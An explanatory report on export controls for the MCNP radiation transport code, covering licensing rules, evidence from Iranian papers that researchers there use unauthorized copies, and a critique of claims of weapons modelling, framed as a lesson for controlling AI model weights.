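# Unauthorized copies of the MCNP radiation transport code in sanctioned states, and what they imply for controlling AI model weights

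## What is MCNP, and who may lawfully hold a copy?

MCNP, short for Monte Carlo N-Particle, is a transport code, a computer program that calculates how neutrons, gamma rays and other particles travel through matter and react with it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons and research laboratory, develops it. US law restricts who may receive MCNP, yet researchers in countries that cannot get a licence publish results obtained with it.

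Their papers are also relevant to controlling AI model weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has the software to run them has the working model. Weights and MCNP are both expensive to develop and almost free to copy, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The US government has distributed licensed copies of MCNP for decades, which gives people concerned about weights evidence to study as well as theory. An important difference is that the government deliberately gives MCNP to thousands of people, while a company that guards its weights tries not to give them to anyone.

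### How a Monte Carlo calculation works

The Monte Carlo method can estimate what fraction of the gamma rays striking a wall 10 cm thick will come out the back. It simulates the rays one at a time, using random numbers to pick what happens to each according to probabilities that physicists have already measured or calculated.

Suppose a gamma ray in this wall travels 5 cm on average before it hits an atom. The computer draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and sets the distance to the first collision at d = −5 ln ξ centimetres. A draw of 0.5 gives 3.5 cm, so the ray collides inside the wall. If the draw is 0.1, the distance is 11.5 cm, which is past the back face, and the computer counts the ray as having passed through. After a collision, the program draws again to determine whether the atom absorbs or scatters the ray. If the ray scatters, further draws set its new direction and remaining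 energy, and then the distance to its next collision. The program repeats these steps until the ray is absorbed or leaves the wall, and the complete sequence for one ray is called a "history".

If every collision absorbed the ray, the answer could be calculated by hand. A ray would get through only when the first draw fell below e^−2, about 0.135, so the right answer is 13.5%, which can be used to check the method. With N histories and a true fraction p, the standard error of the estimated fraction is √(p(1−p)/N). Ten thousand histories give an error of 0.0034, or about 2.5% of the answer. Because the error falls as one over the square root of N, running a hundred times as many histories, a million, reduces it tenfold, to 0.25%.

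This problem is worst for thick shields. If the wall is 50 cm thick instead of 10, only about 45 rays in a million get through, so a million histories leave an error of roughly 15%. Much of the skill in using a transport code is therefore in following more particles in the regions that matter and giving each one less weight, so that the average stays right. Los Alamos runs a week-long class only on these techniques, according to the *MCNP Site Support Newsletter Second Quarter 2025* (Little, Rising and colleagues, 2025). Real geometries are also far more complex than a flat wall, and users now routinely build models from more than 100,000 separate shapes.

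### What people use it for

Most work done with MCNP is civil. Reactor designers use it to calculate how a core behaves, medical physicists to work out radiation doses, and shielding engineers to decide how thick a wall has to be. It is also widely used in criticality safety, to check whether a given arrangement of nuclear fuel, in a storage rack or a transport cask, could accidentally start a chain reaction. Fusion companies, accelerator designers, and space and earth scientists use the code too. The keynote speakers at the July 2025 MCNP users' meeting included engineers from Kairos Power, a reactor company, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

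MCNP raises a weapons concern because a program that tracks neutrons through reactor fuel can track them just as well through the material of a bomb. Valentine (2023), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, calls such programs "enabling technologies" with both peaceful and military uses. Timothy Valentine directs RSICC, which is part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and distributes MCNP.

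### Versions, and the three things in the package

MCNP is a family of codes from Los Alamos. The main line was MCNP4 and then MCNP5, with MCNPX developed alongside it. The laboratory merged MCNP5 and MCNPX into MCNP6, whose first production release came out in 2013. MCNP6.2 followed in 2018, MCNP6.3 in 2023 and the bug-fix release 6.3.1 in 2025. Releases differ in speed and convenience as well as in physics. Little and colleagues report that version 6.3 took 8,460 seconds to read in a model of about 107,000 cells, and that the coming 6.4 does it in 121 seconds.

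To run any version of MCNP, a user needs the executable, which is the form of the program that can only be run, and the nuclear data library, which holds the tables of reaction probabilities. The program cannot calculate anything without these tables, which would supply the 5 cm and the odds of absorption in the wall example. A user may also want the source code, the text that the programmers wrote, to adapt the program to a new machine, change what it calculates, or study how it does the calculation.

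RSICC offers MCNP6 with or without the source code. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises non-US citizens to request only the executable, because requesting the source code may delay approval. Both packages include a manual, test problems and data libraries.

The restriction mainly affects access to the program, since the data are easier to get. An international collaboration finished a new evaluated library, ENDF/B-VIII.1, in August 2024. Los Alamos converted it into the format that MCNP and other Monte Carlo codes use, and announced that it would make the result publicly available in July 2025.

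### An applicant goes through the procedure

RSICC is the only organisation that now distributes MCNP, though a second channel ran through Paris in the 1990s. For example, a doctoral student at a university in Brazil who wants to use the code to calculate the shielding of a hospital treatment room has to get it from RSICC.

She first registers with RSICC, which asks for her full name, her university and its postal address, her residency status and every citizenship she holds. It also requires a university email address and does not accept Gmail accounts. If she works from home, she may give a second address, but only in the same country.

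Next she orders a particular version and writes an end-use statement, which students often have trouble with. In its April newsletter, RSICC (2026) warns that it will reject requests that give too little detail, and that "research", "training" or "education" is not enough. She has to name the type of calculation and what she will apply it to. A photocopied course description is not enough either, and Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests that the instructor write the statement. She must also declare any possible use in the nuclear fuel cycle. RSICC restricts or refuses military, naval propulsion and space uses unless the US government directly supports the work.

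RSICC then checks her university against the government's lists of denied parties and reviews the end use. She must also clear nonproliferation and export control reviews. A well-prepared university request typically takes two weeks, or longer in late August and early September, when students all apply at once. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, RSICC charged $950 for what it calls general approval and $1,188 for cases that needed federal approval, though it charges nothing for work that its government sponsors support.

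Before she gets the files she signs two agreements. In the export control agreement she promises, among other things, that she will not use the program directly or indirectly for weapons of mass destruction, and that the statements on her forms are true. The second is the single-user licence, and it is narrow:

- It covers her alone. She may not pass the program to a colleague down the corridor, even one whose own request RSICC would approve.
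- It covers one version. A licence for MCNP5 gives no right to MCNP6.1.
- It holds only at the university and for the use that she named. When she changes employer she must dispose of her copy and apply again.
- She may not re-export the program, which means taking or sending it to another country, and neither the program nor its manuals may go on the internet.

If a university installs MCNP on a shared cluster, every administrator who could open the files also needs a licence for that exact version, though administrators pay no fee. One named person reports the list of users to RSICC each year. RSICC recommends deleting the source code after installation, because some users have approval only for the executable.

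With terms this tight, it is easy to end up with an unauthorized copy, meaning one held by someone not covered by a valid licence. A graduate who moves to a company in São Paulo and forgets to wipe her laptop has one. So does a government institute in a sanctioned country that obtained the program from a stranger. These are different problems, but any count of unauthorized copies would mix them together.

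### Three groups of countries

The student got through quickly because of where she lives and, assuming she is Brazilian, because of her passport. Both matter under Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the US Department of Energy uses to control nuclear technology and assistance to foreigners. The regulation is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and covers MCNP and codes derived from it.

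Brazil is in Appendix A of the rule, the list of generally authorized destinations. An American exporter needs no advance approval from the department for these destinations but has to report what it transfers. Thailand joined the list in April 2026, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), in *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand*, put the total at 51. One of the 51 is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Chile is on the list only for certain activities. Destinations are both added and removed. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore. Colombia and Egypt appear in a copy of the list that FindLaw, a legal reference site, dates to January 2025 (FindLaw's *10 CFR Pt. 810, App. A*), but not in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* as of September 2025.

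Even in the listed countries, eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* does not extend general authorization to sensitive nuclear technology or to the activities in the rule's next section, which include enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. The Secretary of Energy must approve those case by case, wherever the customer is.

Any transfer to a country outside Appendix A needs specific authorization, granted case by case, unless one of a few exceptions applies. When the Department of Energy rewrote Part 810 in 2015, it kept Russia, India and China in this group. Citizenship matters as much as location, so a Canadian who also holds a Russian passport needs the department's approval before using MCNP on a cluster in Toronto. MCNP may not run on any cluster located in a country outside Appendix A, and RSICC lets some applicants run codes only on its own cloud server. The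 department says that small firms' requests for authorization often involve computer codes, and that a first filing can take up to 40 hours of legal help.

Still, a request that needs specific authorization is not necessarily refused. Valentine's table of packages sent out over the previous decade lists 146 for China, so the centre was supplying users there. How many of them received MCNP is unclear, because the count covers all of RSICC's software and data, some of it under lighter control than MCNP.

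Applicants in the third group have no prospect of success. The 7 June 2016 version of RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement* prohibits distribution to any company or citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria (the barred countries). The ban applies to citizens wherever they live, so it also covers an Iranian doctoral student in Stockholm, whose Swedish supervisor may well hold a licence.

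The form is ten years old, and the State Department has since removed two of the five countries from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It removed Syria on 24 August 2026. Güngör (2026), in *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list*, notes that the only other countries on the list were Cuba, North Korea and Iran, so Sudan had already been removed. Valentine's June 2023 slide on Treasury sanctions also names Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Iran but not Sudan, although it ends in "etc." and so is weak evidence by itself.

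Neither change gives Sudanese or Syrian citizens access to MCNP. Rubio (2026), in *Rescission of Syria’s Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, presented the August decision as a help to private investment, but separate rules govern nuclear software. Neither Sudan nor Syria is in Appendix A, so their citizens would at best need specific authorization, which looks unlikely for a Syrian for now. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export control office, eased its Syria rules in September 2025. But Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Syria remained in the department's Country Group E:1 after the August decision. Anyone who signs RSICC's 2016 form warrants that he is not a citizen of a Country Group E state, so a Syrian could not truthfully sign it even if Syria were removed from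 the five countries the form names. Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department expects to relax its rules further, while sanctions remain on people linked to Syria's past proliferation activities.

For Sudan, the sentence in the form may be the main remaining barrier to obtaining MCNP lawfully. If RSICC dropped it, Sudan would join China and India in the middle group. None of this changes the status of a Sudanese paper from 2017, when the form barred Sudan by name.

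### How many lawful copies there are

By June 2023, Valentine put the number of MCNP copies that RSICC had distributed since 2010 at over 24,000. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), a paper from the same workshop, gives over 23,000, probably because the copies were counted at a different time. Valentine (2024) raised the total to over 26,000 in the February 2024 slides *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, and to over 28,000 in a new edition that December (Valentine, 2024).

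The two later sets of slides also give the numbers by quarter, and the yearly totals are the sums of those quarters. The US government's fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2023 began in October 2022.

| Quarter | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| October–December | 403 | 1,216 |
| January–March | 369 | 732 |
| April–June | 307 | 527 |
| July–September | 603 | 554 |
| Whole year | 1,682 | 3,029 |

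The release of MCNP6.3 in 2023 probably explains much of the jump at the end of that year. Valentine attributes rising demand to new releases and to growing enrolment in nuclear engineering. Because a licence covers only one version, an existing user who wants the new release has to apply again, and RSICC counts another copy. The number of people who have received copies is therefore considerably lower than the 28,000 copies counted.

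Where the copies went matters more for leaks. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* reports that about half went to US universities and organisations supported by RSICC's sponsors, over 22% to other American customers, and over 27% to foreign organisations. Of the 23,000 copies distributed in about thirteen years, more than 6,000 therefore went lawfully outside American institutions, each entrusted to one person who had signed two agreements.

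Valentine also claims that RSICC has sent out over 150,000 packages of all kinds in its sixty years "without issue". That may be a fair description of how the centre handled requests, but it cannot cover what licensees did with the files afterwards, which RSICC would learn only if somebody reported it or an investigator asked. His table of destinations lists 23 countries and territories, from the United States with 44,381 packages down to Finland with 101, and includes none of the five barred countries.

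## Which barred countries publish MCNP results, and from which versions?

Iran does not appear in Valentine's table of destinations, yet Iranian researchers have published results from MCNP since at least 1999 and were still doing so in 2025. The early papers name MCNP4B and MCNP4C, and the recent ones mostly name MCNPX 2.6 and 2.7.

All the evidence below comes from Iran. The literature of Cuba, North Korea, Sudan and Syria has not been searched, so the lack of papers from those countries here does not suggest that nobody there has the code. Even a thorough search would reveal more about some of them than others, because a university that publishes a lot of nuclear research will probably name its software eventually, but a closed institute could use MCNP for decades without publishing anything.

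### Early papers, 1999 to 2009

*Iranian Dual-Use Science and Technology Bibliography* (Gorwitz, 2010) lists Iranian publications in nuclear science, which has both civil and military uses. Gorwitz compiled the list from Iranian databases, nuclear and engineering databases, and journal collections. The Federation of American Scientists hosts it online.

One entry is a 1999 article in *Applied Radiation and Isotopes* that compares borehole measurements with an MCNP simulation. Its title does not include a version number, but an entry for February 2002 specifies MCNP-4B. In that paper, given at the Meeting of Nuclear Physicists and Experts of Iran, A. A. Salehi, N. Vosoughi and M. Shahriari checked their own equations for neutrons in a cylinder against the code. They simplified the problem by giving every neutron the same energy, and ran MCNP with a data library that did the same. In 2007 five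 authors presented a study of X-ray spectra from MCNP4C at a symposium in Honolulu, and in 2009 another group presented an MCNP study of shielding materials at a conference in Rio de Janeiro.

Most entries give only a title and the authors' names, not where they worked. Some people on the list did their research abroad, since Gorwitz includes doctoral theses from Birmingham, Arizona and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The list also misses users, because many authors put only "Monte Carlo" in a title. A 1997 conference paper on neutrons in liquid hydrogen could have used MCNP, another code, or a program its author wrote himself. Iranian physicists were publishing their own Monte Carlo methods by 1972.

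Several entries may also come from one copy of the code, since Shahriari is an author of the 1999 article, the 2002 paper and another MCNP paper from 2004.

The early papers are good evidence that Iranians were using the code, but they don't show that the copies were unauthorized. The RSICC form that bars Iranians by name dates from 2016, and in the 1990s MCNP was also available through a second channel in Paris.

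### Papers from 2023 to 2025

The recent papers give full addresses and describe the simulations in detail, so they are much better evidence. Two are about grid therapy, a treatment for large tumours in which a metal block full of holes splits the radiation beam into many narrow ones.

Mahmoudi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *How much should you worry about contaminant neutrons*, asked whether the block exposes patients and staff to more stray neutrons. They modelled a hospital accelerator and its room in MCNPX 2.7.0, and recommended that staff wait 15 minutes after a treatment before entering the corridor to the room. Eight of the paper's nine addresses are in Iran, and the ninth is a university in Zacatecas, Mexico. The paper names the software openly, with the registered-trademark sign after it.

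Karimi, Das and colleagues used the same version to study why the dose deep in the body is about 10% lower with the grid than without it, in *Beam quality and the mystery behind the lower percentage depth dose* (2024). They had the program tag each photon by whether it had scattered, and found that fewer scattered photons reach that depth with the grid in place. One author works at Northwestern University in Chicago and the rest in Tehran, Ahvaz and Isfahan. Four of the Iranian authors also appear on the 2023 paper, so the two papers are best treated as the work of one group, possibly with one copy.

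The other two papers have no foreign co-authors. Lotfalian, Athari Allaf and Mansouri (2025), in *Lithium borohydride (LiBH4)*, tested a new ingredient for concrete shields and calculated that it would make a shield 40% smaller. All three work at the Islamic Azad University in Tehran. They report using MCNPX 2.7E, and the "E" probably marks an interim build.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of concrete and metal shields in photoneutron reduction* (Jahanimehr and Abtahi, 2025) compares six ways of combining two kinds of concrete in the walls of a radiotherapy room. Both authors work at Imam Khomeini International University in Qazvin. They ran MCNPX 2.6.0 on a machine with a 64-core processor and 16 GB of memory, and the calculations took about two months.

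| Paper | Subject | Version | Iranian institutions | Foreign co-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudi and colleagues, January 2023 | Stray neutrons in radiotherapy | MCNPX 2.7.0 | Eight addresses, among them Tehran University of Medical Sciences and the University of Isfahan | One, in Mexico |
| Karimi and colleagues, February 2024 | Dose in grid therapy | MCNPX 2.7.0 | Tehran University of Medical Sciences, Ahvaz Jundishapur University, University of Isfahan | One, in the United States |
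| Lotfalian and colleagues, winter 2025 | Shielding concrete | MCNPX 2.7E | Islamic Azad University, Tehran | None |
| Jahanimehr and Abtahi, May 2025 | Radiotherapy room walls | MCNPX 2.6.0 | Imam Khomeini International University, Qazvin | None |

Iranian researchers also published MCNP results before 2023. A 2016 paper in *Australasian Physical and Engineering Sciences in Medicine* used MCNP4C to calculate the dose around a prototype iridium source for cancer treatment. A 2017 article in the *Journal of Food Science and Technology* used the same version to work out how long to expose cucumbers to gamma rays to keep them fresh longer. A 2020 paper in *Progress in Nuclear Energy* used MCNPX 2.6 to calculate the behaviour of the core of RAHA, an Iranian design for a reactor that would make medical isotopes.

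None of the four groups in the table mentions a licence or where their copy came from when describing their simulations. This means little, because licensed users rarely mention it either. *Machine Learning-Assisted Optimization of Modular Neutron Shielding Based on Monte Carlo Simulations* (Chen, 2025) describes a Taiwanese shielding study in similar detail and gives only the version, MCNP 6.2. One exception is *Proposed design for the PGAA facility at the TRIGA IPR-R1 research reactor*, a 2013 paper about a Brazilian research reactor, which credits RSICC as the source of its nuclear data library, though not of the program.

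The Iranian groups also had data libraries. Karimi and colleagues name the ones they used for photons and electrons, and Lotfalian and colleagues name a series for neutrons. The data are easier to get than the program, so this adds little to the case for a leak, but it shows that the users had everything they needed for a calculation. The work in the table doesn't show whether anyone in Iran has the source code, since all of it is possible with the executable alone and none of the authors describes changing the program.

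### Who is missing from the sample

The seven recent papers described above are a small, non-random sample. A 2024 survey covered 157 Iranian papers. All seven are in English, have at least a publicly readable abstract, and name the code, so the sample leaves out work in Persian, closed reports, and work that mentions only "a Monte Carlo code". It also leaves out any military work, which is what the US government worries about most.

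A search for the name MCNP also misses Iranian researchers who use other codes. Rasouli, Yahyaee and Masoudi (2024), in *Using ANN for thermal neutron shield designing for BNCT treatment room*, worked on a problem similar to Jahanimehr and Abtahi's. They modelled a treatment room on one in a Tehran hospital and looked for a lighter door that would stop the neutrons, but they used Geant4 instead of MCNP. The papers in the table therefore don't show what share of Iranian radiation research depends on MCNP. Medical physics and shielding are probably overrepresented too, because researchers in those fields publish often and have no reason to be secretive.

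### Do Iranians use older versions than everyone else?

If Iranian users can't get updates from RSICC, they may be stuck with whatever versions have reached them. A rough way to check is to subtract the release year of the version used in each Iranian paper from the paper's publication year, and compare the gaps with those for papers from countries where users can easily get a licence.

Some of the release years are approximate. *Experimental study of concrete activation compared to MCNP simulations* (2019) cites an MCNPX user's manual from 2011, which is a fair date for the 2.7 releases, so version 2.6.0 must be older. *MCNP6 Simulation of Reactions of Interest to FRIB, Medical, and Space Applications* (2014), a Los Alamos paper, dates the production release of MCNP6 to 2013, so version 6.1.1 can't be earlier. *Characterization of TRIGA RC-1 neutron irradiation facilities for radiation damage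 testing* (2019), a study of an Italian research reactor, cites an MCNP5 manual from 2008.

The comparison includes four other papers. *Simulating Radiation Shielding Effectiveness Against Three Neutron Sources* (2023) is from Texas Tech University, and *Antineutrino emission and gamma background characteristics from a thermal research reactor* (2016) is from work on France's OSIRIS reactor. *Nuclear-driven production of renewable fuel additives from waste organics* (2021) and *Nuclear Cogeneration of Methanol and Acetaldehyde from Ethylene Glycol Using Ionizing Radiation* (2023) are from two projects that used models from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia.

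| Paper | Country of the authors or reactor | Version | Release year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2023 | Iran | MCNPX 2.7.0 | About 2011 | About 12 |
| Karimi and colleagues, 2024 | Iran | MCNPX 2.7.0 | About 2011 | About 13 |
| Lotfalian and colleagues, 2025 | Iran | MCNPX 2.7E | About 2011 | About 14 |
| Jahanimehr and Abtahi, 2025 | Iran | MCNPX 2.6.0 | Before 2011 | More than 14 |
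| *Simulating Radiation Shielding Effectiveness*, 2023 | United States | MCNP6.2 | 2018 | 5 |
| Chen, 2025 | Taiwan | MCNP6.2 | 2018 | 7 |
| *Nuclear-driven production*, 2021 | Slovenia | MCNP6.1.1 | 2013 or later | At most 8 |
| *Nuclear Cogeneration*, 2023 | Slovenia | MCNP6.1.1 | 2013 or later | At most 10 |
| *Characterization of TRIGA RC-1*, 2019 | Italy | MCNP5 | 2008 or earlier | At least 11 |
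| *Antineutrino emission*, 2016 | France | MCNPX 2.5.e | Before 2011 | More than 5 |

The Iranian lags are longer than those from Texas, Taiwan and Slovenia, but may not be longer than those from Italy and France, for which the table gives only a minimum. *Shielding design and construction for the XINGZHI cold neutron triple-axis spectrometer* (October 2026) still uses MCNP5, which is at least 18 years old and older than every version in the recent Iranian papers except MCNP4C.

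Licensed users have good reasons to keep an old version. A new release means another application and often another fee. Changing versions can also mean repeating old checks. The Slovenian model of a power reactor had already passed several comparisons with experiments, and a user who moves it to a new release has to confirm that the results still hold. Mahmoudi et al. likewise reused an accelerator model that colleagues had already tested against measurements, so they might have stayed with MCNPX 2.7.0 even if they'd had the newest MCNP6.

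None of the recent Iranian papers mentions MCNP6, which had been out for twelve years by 2025. This could mean that MCNP6 has been harder to get, perhaps because RSICC's controls became stricter or its users more careful. But the sample is too small to tell. The four papers in the first table come from three separate groups. If half of all Iranian groups that use the code had moved to MCNP6, the chance that three groups picked at random would all still be using MCNPX is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If only a quarter had moved, the chance would be 42%. These groups were also not picked at random, since a search for "MCNPX" mostly finds people who use MCNPX. A single Iranian paper with good evidence of an MCNP6 run would be enough to show that the newer code has reached Iran.

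The lag also doesn't measure how long a version took to reach Iran, because a paper shows only the latest date the version could have arrived. Karimi and colleagues may have had MCNPX 2.7.0 since 2011. MCNP4B must have been available to Iranian researchers by February 2002 and MCNPX 2.7.0 by January 2023, and an earlier paper that names either version would make its date earlier. The calculations also predate publication. Lotfalian and colleagues submitted their manuscript in June 2024, and it appeared the following winter.

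Authors sometimes get the version wrong. *Exploring the Physical and Biological Aspects of BNCT with a Carboranylmethylbenzo[b]acridone Compound*, from 2022, names "MCNPX version 6.1". No such version exists, and the authors probably meant MCNP6.1. A version number in a single paper is therefore weak evidence.

### From a paper to an unauthorized copy

A paper with MCNP results shows that somebody ran the program. Even this depends on the authors' word, although inventing pages of consistent results would be harder than running the code. It doesn't show who typed the commands, where the computer was, or what licence covered the copy. To get from the paper to an unauthorized copy, it helps to apply four rules:

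- **The authors must report their own runs.** Lotfalian and colleagues also mention a 2024 study that used MCNPX to model a beam line at a small research reactor in Isfahan. That is a lead to another paper and not a second result of theirs.
- **Every author must work in a barred country.** If one of them works elsewhere, that person may have run the code under a licence of their own.
- **The paper should be later than June 2016,** the date of RSICC's form. For older papers, someone has to establish separately what the rules were at the time.
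- **Papers with overlapping authors count once,** because they may all depend on a single copy.

The papers by Lotfalian and colleagues and by Jahanimehr and Abtahi meet all four. The two grid therapy papers fail the second, since a colleague in Mexico or Chicago could in principle have done the calculations. That seems unlikely for Karimi and colleagues, who describe a set of four servers and have only one American among six authors, but the paper doesn't rule it out. *Introduction of Graphene/h-BN Metamaterial as Neutron Radiation Shielding* (Hassanpour, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2022) has eight authors with addresses in Malaysia, Iran and Bangladesh, and there is no way to tell which of them ran MCNPX.

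The two strongest papers could still be misleading, for example if an unnamed friend abroad ran the calculations as a favour. That is plausible for a quick job, but tying up a 64-core machine for two months is a lot to ask. Running the calculations would also break the terms of the friend's licence.

The authors could instead have logged in to a licensed computer in another country. No copy would then have entered Iran, but the copy they used would still be unauthorized in the sense used here, because they had no licence.

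The US government could also have made an exception. Valentine's table doesn't completely rule this out, since a country that received only a few dozen packages would not appear in it. But an exception would contradict the plain wording of RSICC's form, and it seems unlikely that the government would make one for a study of concrete walls. The form bars citizens and companies, but a paper lists employers, not citizenship. That sentence of the form might therefore not cover a foreigner on the staff of an Iranian university, who would still need specific authorization under Part 810.

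The remaining possibility is that a university obtained MCNPX 2.6.0 or 2.7.0 while an earlier form was in force, since both versions came out before the 2016 form. This would matter if Iranians could get a licence in those years. Even then, the licence would be unlikely to cover a different project in 2025.

It is more likely that people at Iranian universities are using MCNPX without a licence than that any of these explanations is true. This conclusion is also safer for Iran as a whole than for either paper alone. Even if each paper had a one in three chance of an innocent explanation, which is generous, the chance that both did would be only one in nine, assuming the two were independent. The other Iranian papers lower the odds further, but by less than their number suggests, because a mistake about the licensing rules would affect all of them.

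"Unauthorized" describes the copy, not the conduct of the people who used it. The authors may never have signed an agreement with RSICC, and so may not have broken one. They may have found the program already installed on a department computer and not know how it got there.

The papers don't help with that question either. A physics forum user, random_soldier, asked it in the thread *How Did University of Tehran Researchers Gain Access to MCNP Software?* after reading a Tehran paper on neutron moderators. One reply was that a licensee can always ignore the agreement, and another was that Iran had probably paid someone with access. Neither included any evidence, and the second closed the discussion.

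### Why papers from China, India or Pakistan prove less

The same inference doesn't work for specific-authorization countries, because a researcher there may have a valid licence. *Simulation of the cement measurement based on the pulse DT neutron generator*, from 2021, describes an MCNP5 model of a device for testing cement, built around a neutron generator from Northeast Normal University in China. The paper mentions that MCNP6 is newer but uses MCNP5. The copy may be an old licensed one, but the description of the simulation doesn't show whether it is. The same uncertainty applies to papers from India or Pakistan.

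A count of users could give stronger evidence of unauthorized copying than any single paper. The 146 packages that RSICC sent to China in a decade set an upper limit on the single-user copies of MCNP that went there directly in that time. If a survey found 500 people in China who had personally run versions released during that decade, most of them would probably have been using unauthorized copies. The survey would have to count only users of those versions, because someone with an older licence might still be using it lawfully. It would also have to leave out people who got their licence while working abroad. Most importantly, it would have to count users rather than authors, since a paper with eight authors may have only one who ran the code.

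## Do these papers point to weapons work?

Most of these papers, read individually, don't point to weapons work. A university with an unauthorized copy of MCNP may use it only to calculate radiation shielding for hospital walls. But one group of analysts who read Iranian papers in bulk reached a much more worrying conclusion.

In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) searched several hundred recent Iranian academic publications for computer modelling that could help someone develop a nuclear weapon, and examined 157 of them closely. Gorwitz also compiled the 2010 bibliography that lists the early MCNP papers, and Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group behind the study. The modelling they looked for included simulations of explosives and of materials under extreme pressure, for which MCNP is no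 use, as well as calculations of how neutrons behave. MCNP and its relatives were the most common codes they found for the neutron calculations.

The study claims that Iran was "disregarding, likely violating" Section T, a part of the 2015 nuclear deal that bans certain modelling. It also claims that this research has given Iran people and methods that would shorten the time to a bomb if its leaders decided to build one. The second claim is much easier to support because it doesn't require evidence of intent.

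### What Section T bans

The 2015 deal between Iran and six other countries dealt mostly with uranium and plutonium. Section T was an attempt to cover the work of turning that material into a weapon. In it, Iran agreed to stay away from:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, whether Iran designs, develops, acquires or merely uses them
- systems that set off explosives at many points at once, if they are suitable for a nuclear device
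- high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, if they are suitable for developing such a device
- neutron sources driven by explosives.

The Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the deal, could allow Iran the detonation systems and the cameras for non-nuclear purposes, but the deal made no such exception for modelling.

The modelling ban depends on what somebody simulates, not which program they use, so a researcher who runs MCNP on a treatment room hasn't broken it. Gorwitz and colleagues argue that MCNP can fall under Section T because people use it to model the effects of nuclear weapons. This argument seems weak, since calculating what radiation does to equipment is different from simulating the device that produced it. To show that an MCNP paper broke the ban, someone would need evidence that the authors were modelling an explosive device or helping somebody who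 was.

Nobody was in a good position to gather that evidence. Gorwitz and colleagues write that Section T "was never implemented in any serious way", and that some of the people who designed it thought it could not be verified. Verification is hard because a simulation can run on an office computer and gives an inspector nothing to look at from outside. The United States left the deal in 2018. Gorwitz and colleagues still use Section T as a benchmark for judging Iran, which is reasonable, but "likely violating" is their own reading of published papers, not an inspector's finding.

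### The argument from cover stories

If the papers look civil, why suspect them? The authors' answer is that Iran has hidden weapons research behind civil titles before.

According to the study, Iran ran a crash weapons programme called the Amad Plan in the early 2000s. Many of its people later moved to a defence research organisation known by its Persian initials, SPND. Much of the evidence comes from the Nuclear Archive, a collection of Iranian files that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018. One of the files is a research proposal titled "Proposal for Non-Industrial Research Project". It starts from reactor theory, but the text makes clear that the subject is an explosion. The project was to take place at Imam Hussein University, under a physicist whom the study describes as a key leader of the Amad Plan.

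Another document, which the *Times* of London revealed in 2009, sets out four years of neutron research. It proposes moving equipment to universities under ordinary-looking agreements and hiring graduate students for some of the neutron calculations. According to the study, the students might not have fully known what they were involved in. The study also quotes a Defence Ministry spokesman who said in 2024 that SPND had contracts with 100 universities and 1,200 companies.

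The annex to a November 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had similarly described defence research centres that used university laboratories and students (IAEA, 2011). The agency had also received information that a senior official of those centres asked Shahid Beheshti University in 2005 for help with calculations relevant to a bomb. This information came from member states rather than the agency's own discoveries, but it does mean that one institute is not the only source for the claim about universities.

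So a university address doesn't rule out weapons work, but that doesn't make an ordinary paper evidence of a weapons programme. If a paper about shielding would look the same with or without a hidden purpose, you can't tell from reading it whether there was one. The 100 contracts add little evidence, because SPND serves all branches of the armed forces and most of what they want from universities may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

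### How much can 157 papers prove?

Gorwitz and colleagues chose the 157 papers for their apparent relevance to weapons. They left out papers that didn't seem relevant, so the number doesn't measure how much Iranian research is suspicious.

It would help to know how many such papers a country publishes when it has no weapons programme. Iran has a power reactor at Bushehr, research reactors in Tehran and Isfahan, and many nuclear engineers and medical physicists, so it would publish a lot of neutron calculations even without a weapons programme.

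Suppose you start out 30% confident that Iran was modelling weapons in these years. You think a collection of papers like this was 95% likely if Iran was doing so and 90% likely if it wasn't. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 95/90 gives 0.45, which is a probability of 31%, so the 157 papers raise your confidence by one percentage point. A single piece of evidence five times as likely with a weapons programme as without one would raise it from 30% to 68%.

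These figures are made up, and the true ratio could be higher. One way to estimate it would be to run the same search on a country such as Spain, which also has reactors and physicists but no suspected weapons programme. The study has no comparison of this kind.

### The uses it cites

The study describes or cites about twenty papers that used MCNP, and most of them have an obvious civil purpose. One from 2022 is about protecting the heart and lungs when surgeons treat a breast tumour with electrons. Another, from 2024, is about tests of a type of rubber as a neutron shield. Others are about simulated accidents in power reactors, or the design of a shield for a person standing next to a neutron generator.

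The authors don't deny these uses, and they note that many Western universities have MCNP too. They include the papers because the same knowledge could serve a weapons programme. For example, they point out that weapons workers also need protection from neutrons. By that standard, the Iranian studies of concrete walls would also qualify, as would most shielding research in the world. They add that one author of the breast cancer paper had previously published with a man associated with SPND.

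The same reasoning leads the study to stranger choices outside neutron physics. It includes a 2023 paper on how truck tyres grip the road, written by an Iranian scientist and researchers at a Canadian university, because the commercial software they used, PAM, could also simulate parts of a weapon colliding. The interest in PAM has a basis, since the IAEA reported in February 2008 that it had questioned Iran about PAM "shock" software. But those questions don't establish how anyone used the software, and the tyre paper probably has nothing to do with weapons.

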